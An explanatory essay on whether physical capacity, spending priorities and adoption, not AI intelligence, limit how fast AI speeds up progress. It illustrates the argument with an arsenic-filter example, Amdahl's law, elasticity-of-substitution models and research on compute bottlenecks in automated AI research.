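# Would physical resources and spending priorities, rather than intelligence, limit how fast AI speeds up progress?

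## The claim and the three limits it combines

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work of scientists and engineers, and some forecasters expect it to compress decades of research into a few years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

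A common objection is that progress may not be fast even if AI is highly intelligent. On this view, a discovery changes little until someone tests it, manufactures it, delivers it to the people who need it and pays for each step. These steps require laboratory time, factory space, energy, shipping and money, and better thinking does not by itself supply more of them. Past some point, further gains in intelligence would therefore add little, and the pace of progress would depend on how fast physical capacity grows and how people choose to use it.

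That reply runs several different shortages together. They are easier to tell apart with a single product in view.

### One product from idea to use

An AI system might design the membrane coating for a cheap cartridge that filters arsenic out of well water. Intelligence helps most at this stage, because the system can absorb the published chemistry, propose thousands of candidate materials, simulate how each would behave and reject most of them within days.

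Then someone has to find out whether the coating works. Technicians make samples, pump real well water through them and check whether the membrane still traps arsenic after a year of use. Better thinking can reduce the number of samples and may suggest a way to age a membrane artificially, but some of the waiting will probably remain, as will the need for benches and pumps. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, makes the same point about defence technology. AI can speed up the ideas, but only wind tunnels, test ranges and high-temperature chambers can confirm which ones work, so a shortage of these facilities limits how fast the country can develop anything new. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to far superhuman ability, limits its argument for faster research to the cognitive part of the work. Artificial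 researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, and how much extra computing power helps with that depends on the field.

A filter that passes its tests still has to be made in a factory. The membrane would be made on a coating line, a machine that spreads a thin layer of material on a moving sheet. Coating lines are capital goods, meaning machines, buildings and equipment that firms use to produce other things. They also have a lead time, the time from ordering a machine or plant to having it in use. AI might design the whole plant in an afternoon, but the steel would still take months to arrive. A clever enough engineer could perhaps avoid most of the wait by redesigning the membrane so that existing machines could make it.

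Finished cartridges travel by lorry and container ship. Good planning fits more of them into the same lorries and ships and shortens the routes, but even a perfectly planned fleet has limited room. Each household then has to install the cartridge, trust it and replace it when it wears out.

The design still matters at this late stage. Amodei points out that malaria has been hard to eradicate because patients need treatment each time they catch it, whereas a vaccine that each person needs only once would make the logistics much simpler. Similarly, a membrane that lasted ten years instead of one would remove about nine tenths of the replacements that factories and ships have to supply. Any argument about scarce factories has to allow for the fact that better design at the start can reduce the work needed at every later stage.

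### Build, reassign or pay

Suppose the filter works and a hundred million households need one, but the world makes only a million a year. Production could be that low for quite different reasons.

There may be too few coating lines, so that output would fall far short even if every suitable line on earth ran day and night on filters. This is a physical limit, meaning that too little plant, material, energy or transport exists to do the work now. The remedy is to build more, and how soon that helps depends on the lead time.

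Alternatively, plenty of coating lines may exist, but their owners have contracts to coat packaging film on them. This is an allocation limit, meaning that the capacity exists but its owners have committed it to other uses. The lines can be reassigned without building new ones, either by outbidding the packaging firms or by government order, but the world then goes without that packaging. Governments can use a priority rating, a mark on an order that obliges suppliers to fill it before others, though this adds no coating lines. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary on the idea of a US government effort to build human-level AI, explains that the American "DX" rating would put federal agencies at the front of the queue for any equipment, services and goods they thought necessary, but would not let them seize private assets.

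In another possible case, the machine-makers can take more orders and a site is ready, but no one signs the contract. The households with poisoned wells have little money, and no company, charity or government has decided to pay for them. This is a funding limit, because someone could build the capacity if those with the money chose to pay for it.

The physical limit and the funding limit can look alike, since in both cases there is no factory. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a buyer with enough money could remove the limit immediately. One limit can also give way to the other. When a government commits to paying for a factory, the funding limit ends, but a physical limit remains until the plant opens. A physical limit today may exist only because somebody declined to spend the money five years ago.

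In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined how large a training run a US national project could support. It estimated that the power supply might cost about $8 billion, leaving plenty of room in the budget to pay extra for speed. Alternatively, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry, to requisition electricity from plants near the large data-centre projects at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania. Bringing either project up to 7.4 gigawatts would take only about 2% of generating capacity in Texas or 6% in Pennsylvania. Epoch AI therefore expects that, at least for a while, chips rather than electricity would be the bottleneck, the input whose shortage sets the pace of the whole process.

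### What extra intelligence buys

Amodei's essay frames the question in terms of the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much more gets done when thinking improves and everything else stays the same. Economists talk about marginal returns to labour, land and capital in the same way. Adding more of one input may help little if another is scarce. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, so hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. Amodei uses the idea to reject two extremes, that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

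He then guesses at what would run short once intelligence is abundant:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals grow at fixed rates, and many experiments have to come one after another because each builds on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people can today.
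- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples include the legal requirements on clinical trials, and nuclear power, which works technically but has had much less impact than it could have.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, appear to be unbreakable.

This list is more about discovery than mass production. Factories and ships hardly appear in it. Money comes in only indirectly, because getting the missing data from the bigger accelerator depends partly on who pays for it.

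Amodei expects these shortages to limit progress most at first, and less as AI finds ways around them, for example by replacing an experiment on live animals with one in a dish, or by improving the clinical trial system. He thinks the rate of major biological discoveries could rise tenfold or more, but he is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because experiments and hardware need a certain number of repeated attempts. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He presents all of this as educated guesswork, and he heads a company that sells the technology. He does not measure the marginal return to intelligence.

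Some readers of the essay found it too cautious. They doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these obstacles have no way round, since AI would bring many times more intellectual labour to each of them than civilisation has so far spent on any topic. Amodei had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he wrote that AI will probably help to create smarter AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence end up limiting the pace. The objection has some force, since nobody has shown that workarounds are rare, but it hardly addresses how long they take. If AI finds a coating that ordinary printing presses can apply, the shortage of coating lines ends almost at once. If the workaround is a new kind of robot that builds coating lines, someone first has to test and build the robot, which is subject to the same limits.

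The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input dominates the result. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition of a bottleneck task, taken from the economist Pascual Restrepo. A task is a bottleneck if, along any path on which total output grows without limit, either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks meet this definition. This assumption cannot settle the dispute, because it is close to what the optimists deny.

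The most ambitious workaround would be full automation, a hypothetical state in which AI and robots can do all the work people now do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier economic work arguing that explosive growth requires full automation, because rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain growth while other essential tasks lag behind. Even with full automation, growth would depend on the savings rate, which is the share of output that people invest rather than consume. The ceiling would be the self-reproduction rate, also called the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which industry can grow when it reinvests all its output.

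### Two claims that sound similar

The argument about resources doesn't depend on whether AI keeps improving, though people often hear it as a prediction that AI will stop. The filter would have to wait for its coating line however good a chemist its designer was. The argument is most interesting if AI does keep improving.

The other neighbouring claim is that law, habit and organisational change slow adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made this case in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) and restated it later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities advance rapidly, so they see no reason why people should join their side after a disappointing model or leave it after a breakthrough.

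Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to effect into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Developers first produce a capable model, then turn it into useful products. Individual users then learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws change, which often requires many parties to act together. The guide illustrates the third stage with "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering and which hardly anyone was using nearly a year after their first release. It illustrates the fourth with air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the consequences of not modernising have become plain. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

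If slow adoption limited the filter's spread, warehouses would be full. The factory would have made the cartridges and ships would have delivered them, but the water authority would not have approved them, or villagers would prefer the old well. More factory capacity or a priority rating would not help. Under a physical or allocation limit, buyers would be willing but deliveries would be late. A funding limit is harder to spot, because people who need the filter but cannot pay for it place no orders.

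The two arguments do share a structure. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. A shortage of factories is such a limit, and so is an outdated law. Amodei's list also includes both kinds, since his "constraints from humans" are mostly about adoption. The economist Tyler Cowen, replying in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress because of human imperfections and existing institutional and legal constraints. He did not mention a lack of machines, so his disagreement with Amodei is about adoption.

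### Why the question is live in 2026

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They said the companies were close to fully automating AI research and development. IFP, a US think tank, examined the letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but found that how much AI capabilities would then accelerate is less well understood.

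AI research is among the fields where intelligence alone should achieve the most, since it needs no ships or coating lines. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies several inputs that could hold it back. Human labour could run short if AI agents can do only some parts of research, perhaps because they lack "taste", the judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. Data could also run short, as could computing power for experiments and for training new models. Whether any of these becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, that is, on how much a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the others. Computing power comes from chips, power plants and data centres, so limited factory capacity can delay even software research.

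## How a scarce input caps the gain from more intelligence

Suppose the arsenic filter takes two years to develop, with one year of thinking followed by one year of pumping well water through samples. If AI makes the thinking instant, the testing still takes a year, so the whole project goes twice as fast. In general, if thinking takes a share s of a project's time and becomes instant, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−s). With s = 0.9, the factor is 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up.

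Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which cuts the filter project from 24 months to about 13. Thinking a thousand times faster saves only about one month more. But the formula assumes that testing still takes a year. If AI found a reliable way to age a membrane in a month, the project would take one month instead of 24.

### When one input can replace another

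Economists describe the trade between thinking and physical work with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·I^ρ + (1−a)·P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, such as the number of working designs a laboratory finishes in a year. I is the amount of intelligence it can use, and P is the amount of physical input, such as benches, pumps and test time. The weight on intelligence is a, which is between 0 and 1, and the weight on physical input is 1−a. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so ρ = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 gives an elasticity of 2. At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit as ρ approaches 0, I^a·P^(1−a), which has an elasticity of 1.

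The table shows output when both inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5). The physical input P is 1 except in the last column.

| Elasticity | I = 1 | I = 10 | I = 1,000 | I = 1,000 and P = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | about 2 | about 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | about 32 | about 45 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | about 266 | about 273 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/I + 0.5/P). As I grows, 0.5/I shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2P. The first tenfold increase in intelligence adds 0.8 to output, the next hundredfold increase adds less than 0.2, and any further increase would add almost nothing. Doubling the physical input then raises output from about 2 to about 4. At an elasticity of 2, the same doubling adds less than 3%, because the laboratory can do nearly everything by thinking.

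Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but that ceiling can be very high. With equal weights and P = 1, the ceiling is about 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.3, 2 at 0.5 and 512 at 0.9. At 0.9, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would raise output about 17 times, still far below the ceiling. The claim that scarce equipment will soon make extra intelligence nearly useless therefore requires evidence that the elasticity is well below 1.

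### A model of research

Benjamin F. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, used a formula of the same family to work out how much AI could speed up research. He divides a research project into many tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and analysing them. People can do all the tasks and machines can do some. In the model, machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. Each laboratory has a fixed budget and gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a researcher would.

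The speed of progress then depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, which Jones writes as θ (theta). θ plays the same role as ρ in the formula above. In most of his examples, θ is −1, so the elasticity between tasks is 0.5.

Jones first considers machines that improve but keep the same tasks. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries, which leaves one-third for everything else. Even if all the machines became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast, the product of two equal gains. First, the machines' tasks would no longer limit progress, which would make it 1/(1−1/3) = 1.5 times as fast. Second, the laboratory would no longer pay for those tasks, so it could hire 50% more researchers and speed up progress by another factor of 1.5.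 Jones assumes that it can hire them at the going wage, since research makes up only about 3% of the economy. If every laboratory tried to hire at once and there were too few trained people, wages would rise and this second gain would shrink.

AI is also only one kind of machine. If AI does half of the non-human tasks and the other equipment stays the same, even infinite intelligence would make progress only 44% faster.

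The gains become much larger when AI takes over work that people do now. If machines are infinitely productive, progress can go up to 4 times as fast when AI takes over 25% of the human tasks, 9 times at 50%, and 225 times at 90%. The gain is much smaller if machines take over tasks without getting better at them. If they do half of the tasks today and take over the rest without improving, progress goes 2.25 times as fast.

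Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is roughly how much economic growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution. With θ at −1, a tenfold speed-up is possible only once AI has taken over about half of the tasks humans now do, however intelligent it is. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80%, they would have to become only about 10 times as productive. On these numbers, Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology would require AI to take over at least half of what biologists do, probably including a good deal of lab work.

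Jones explains how to forecast the gain for machine learning, though he does not work out a full forecast for any field. PaperBench is a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate 20 published machine-learning papers. It divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best system in 2025 could do 21% of the work. If people previously did everything and AI became infinitely productive at that 21%, replication would be about 1.6 times as fast by Jones's formula. If the share rose to 80%, the limit would be 25 times. The 2025 share is therefore a poor guide to later systems, and replicating a paper leaves out the work of deciding what to study.

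In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ, which reflects how strong bottlenecks are, for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they compared teams with different members, so they did not observe what happens when a machine becomes a thousand times better at something.

Jones relies on examples as evidence that bottlenecks are strong. His computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step in drug design far faster without speeding up the whole process very much. These examples suggest strong bottlenecks, though in both the machine took over only a narrow part of the work.

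Even the smaller gains would matter over a long period. Benjamin Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose by 44%, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Faster research in one field may do little for the economy if other fields stay slow. Jones therefore expects bottlenecks both within each research process and when the economy combines the results. Economists call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links".

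Aghion, Jones and Jones had earlier asked how AI could fit with the roughly constant growth rates of the past, when people were already automating a great deal of work. They concluded that bottlenecks might limit the effect of automation on growth, but that growth could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, then tried to measure how much the weak links matter. (This Jones is Charles I. Jones, who also worked on the earlier study with Benjamin Jones.)

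They first ask what would happen if machines did some set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is now the share of GDP that pays for those tasks and σ (sigma) is the elasticity between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less at their preferred value of 0.3. They also consider a much larger case, in which AI does half of all paid human work infinitely well. That work accounts for about a third of GDP, so GDP would rise by only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and it would more than triple at 0.75.

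The gain is only 18% partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. Suppose they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the current workers. The same production function would then give a gain of nearly 50%, which is still small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace workers. One review of many such studies supports an average of 0.3, while other recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because the studies also include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines, and so overstate how easily one fixed task can replace another.

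They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should spend a growing share of their income on it as it gets cheaper. The share of US business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%. That decline is what we would expect if the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs were below 1.

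Like Benjamin Jones's model, their history of automation implies that giving machines more tasks matters more than improving them at the tasks they already have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, the country would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital) by 2023. The estimate is fragile because they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when. If automation was actually half as fast as they estimate, their evidence that machines improve much faster than people almost disappears.

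Most of the weak links would therefore have to be removed before growth sped up much, as Charles Jones also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Suppose machines could eventually do 95% of tasks infinitely well, but people still had to do the other 5%, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would end up about 3.6 times as high. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

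Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary greatly with the pace of automation. If automation continues at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and every task is eventually automated, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers as preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a commentary on their work, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the importance that economists give to weak links.

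### Can the ceiling move?

A few years ago, people who made the bottleneck objection seldom quantified it. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, defined as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. For example, some critics had claimed that physical limits would soon stop growth, but had not shown convincingly how much growth those limits would allow.

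Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warned against high confidence because the forecast applied economic models to conditions where they were untested. They also listed physical bottlenecks among the open questions.

One of their own examples shows why that question mattered. Using 2023 chip prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain does, they estimated that an AI able to replace one worker might cost about $15,000. If society invested about a fifth of its output in such AI and other capital, growth could exceed 30% a year even without new technology. But investment can increase every input in this example, so none is permanently scarce in the way the critics had in mind. They acknowledged that robots would add to the cost, since some industrial models cost around $100,000 each.

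The two Jones models have since provided many of the missing numbers. But they offer little information about factories, because they divide the economy into tasks and spending rather than machines with lead times.

Erdil and Besiroglu also pointed out that a ceiling on how much AI can raise output does not rule out very fast growth on the way there, which applies to these newer models too. In the case where machines do 95% of tasks infinitely well, output rises 3.6 times. Spread over 30 years, that rise adds about 4% a year to growth. Over five years, it would add about 29% a year, which is almost explosive growth by their definition. So even someone who accepts Jones and Tonetti's elasticity could expect a few years of extraordinary growth if automation came quickly enough.

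The elasticity may also change over time. Economists usually estimate it from fairly small changes over short periods, whereas the argument about AI concerns enormous changes over decades. A filter factory that runs short of coating lines this month can do little about it, but in ten years it could redesign the filter to need no coating. Jones and Tonetti accept part of this, since in their model machines replace workers more easily when firms can automate new tasks.

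The history of computers is probably the best evidence that scarce inputs still limit the gain after businesses have had plenty of time to reorganise. Computing power has grown enormously over half a century, yet computers' share of income fell after 2000. But until recently computers could do only a limited range of tasks. If AI can do most tasks, fewer would be left to hold back output, even if the elasticity of substitution never changed. Estimates for AI research itself disagree about whether that elasticity is above or below 1.

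The ceiling also rises if the physical input grows. At an elasticity of 0.5 and very high intelligence, output in the worked example is about 2P, so if laboratories and factories doubled every year, output would too. How fast automated industry could expand therefore matters at least as much as how intelligent AI becomes. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of AI that can do essentially all work, found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up that rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it.

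Research could nevertheless help to pay for its own expansion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled two feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In the first, advances in each field of research help the other fields. In the second, new technology raises output, and society spends some of the extra output on more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

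In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a "singularity", when growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. Infinite growth is impossible in practice, so the result is better evidence that growth could accelerate sharply than of how far it would go. They also found that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

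The two sides disagree largely about that condition. Jones and Tonetti also include a loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, but it works slowly while weak links remain. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to their paper, puts growth in their fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

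## What research needs besides thinking

The physical input P in the formula above differs greatly from field to field. A mathematician needs little beyond a computer and colleagues who can check a proof. An AI researcher may need thousands of chips to try out an idea, and a chemist needs furnaces, samples and time for experiments to run. The same improvement in AI could therefore speed up these fields by very different amounts.

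Spending roughly shows how research divides between labour and other inputs. Labour makes up around 70% of US spending on research and development (R&D), according to National Science Foundation data cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). That is close to the two-thirds that Benjamin Jones used. Labour spending also covers work other than thinking, such as technicians preparing samples and repairing pumps.

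Even if thinking did account for the full 70% of what laboratories spend today, that share alone wouldn't determine how much AI could add. The limit also depends on how well laboratories could manage without more equipment, which the elasticity measures. Suppose thinking improves a thousandfold and nothing else changes. At an elasticity of 1, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes, total research effort rises about 126-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only 3.3-fold.

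### Mathematics and software

Mathematics comes closest to research by thought alone. Other mathematicians check a proof by reading it, or a program called a proof assistant checks each step. If AI produces proofs faster than people can read them, human reading speed limits progress unless software does the checking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that rapid progress will come earliest in work of this kind, where answers are easy to check, and that messier fields will progress more slowly.

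Software should be nearly as favourable, because copying a finished program costs almost nothing. But a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, we would expect roughly this result if writing code were a bit more than a third of the work behind a release and the rest went no faster. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of the range and more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding.

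Figures from Anthropic follow a similar pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites the company's report that each engineer merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity gain at about four times, and even that is probably too high.

These gaps arise because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with the rest of the product and accept responsibility for releasing it, not because machines are in short supply. AI may take over much of the reviewing and testing, which would narrow the gap between coding and releases. A shortage of users with time to try new software would be harder to overcome.

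### Computing power for AI experiments

AI research is also mostly software, but its experiments use a lot of computing power, or "compute". To test a new training method, researchers usually train small models with and without it, compare the results, and repeat with larger models. A method that does well in these tests may be used in the final training run, which produces the model the company releases.

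Experiments and other development work cost AI companies far more than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to final training runs. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

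These companies also spend very differently from a typical laboratory. Epoch AI found that in the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on all its staff. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff.

Researchers can spend heavily on compute and still be held back more by something else. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 US AI researchers. When asked what they would spend a doubled budget on first, about half chose hiring people and only about a fifth chose compute. They also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and wanted more of it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and most respondents were academics, who may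 never have planned projects they couldn't afford. It still suggests that much ordinary AI research would benefit from more thinking, even without more chips.

At the leading companies, compute looks more restrictive. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five current or former researchers at such companies. It asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

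Most of the five interviewees still expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint. One said experiments already had to wait for chips. The interviewees thought AI workers could get much more out of each chip-hour by removing subtle bugs, stopping hopeless experiments early and choosing better ones. Small experiments would benefit most, because most of the effort goes into coding them. But small experiments can mislead. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one interviewee thought it might have done nothing for the much smaller GPT-2.

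The researchers guessed that AI progress overall might go between 2 and 20 times as fast. Five people from the interviewers' own network are a tiny sample, and they were speaking in March 2024, before AI agents did much research work. Their range is also wide enough to include nearly every position in the argument about elasticity, as the formula with equal weights shows:

| Elasticity between thinking and compute | Speed-up from 900 times the thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
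|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | about 5 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | about 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 30 | none |

A twofold speed-up fits an elasticity of 0.5, and a twentyfold speed-up fits one of about 0.93.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity. They asked whether better algorithms could produce still better algorithms at an ever-increasing rate with no additional hardware. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

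dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour, including AI workers. F combines compute and labour using the production function described above, and θ is a constant (unrelated to Jones's θ). The exponent φ determines whether earlier progress makes further improvements easier or harder, and λ accounts for the waste when many researchers work at once.

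If the elasticity is below 1 and compute stays fixed, F has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the explosion without AI. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can keep accelerating if φ and λ add up to more than 1, which they consider possible.

To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. If a company reacts by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs probably replace each other easily. This gave an elasticity of 2.58. They then assumed instead that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. The new estimate was −0.10, which is impossible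 in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking would add nothing without more large experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. The data cover only 27 company-years, and for all of them Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate can hardly show what happens when it does. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute another way, which would put a ceiling on progress after all. The later figures from Denain and Wu also suggest that OpenAI used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently.

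Tom Davidson had already argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute would probably become a bottleneck only late in such an explosion. He was replying to Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research had a similar elasticity, fixed hardware would limit it to about six times today's speed.

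Davidson gives several reasons why AI research should be more flexible than a factory:

- The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold.
- Those estimates concern more workers, whereas AI workers could also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in another survey gave a median guess that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.
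- More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the supply of experiments grows even if the hardware doesn't.
- Some improvements need few large experiments, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. Researchers could concentrate on whichever route needed the least compute.

A sceptic can reply to the third point that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that a company can run only a limited number of them. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell each year over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is probably his best evidence, although the number of researchers was also growing quickly and may have made up for the shortage.

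His own estimate of the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, largely because he considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. But Forethought's interviewees gave a range for that maximum that starts at 2. He sees only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow a hundred-thousandfold within a year without more hardware.

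### Is the loop already strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, describes their earlier estimates as inconclusive. It takes a more direct approach and asks how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research. AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (AI gain from better algorithms) > 1

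The paper sets the first term at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and this makes the third term about 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research at Anthropic became four times as productive over that period, as its staff estimated, productivity rose about 9% per point. On these figures the loop cannot yet sustain itself, though the gain per point is probably rising, according to the paper.

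That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The paper also lists a newer estimate that they become ten times as efficient each year rather than three. If we use that figure and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7% per point and the loop is already strong enough. But the staff's fourfold estimate may be too high, and research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

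Hardware could also matter because many recent algorithmic improvements appear to help mainly in very large models. Even a brilliant new algorithm might achieve little until the company had enough chips to train a large enough model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves both kinds of compute bottleneck out of its model, so its results apply only to how far AI can replace human thinking.

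The supply of compute is also growing quickly, which would raise any limit it places on AI research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

### Laboratory science

Laboratories cannot expect their equipment to double every nine months. Much of their work is also waiting, like the year spent testing the arsenic filter. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors would all have to wait for data from the physical world, and suggested using abundant AI labour to design laboratories that produce results faster.

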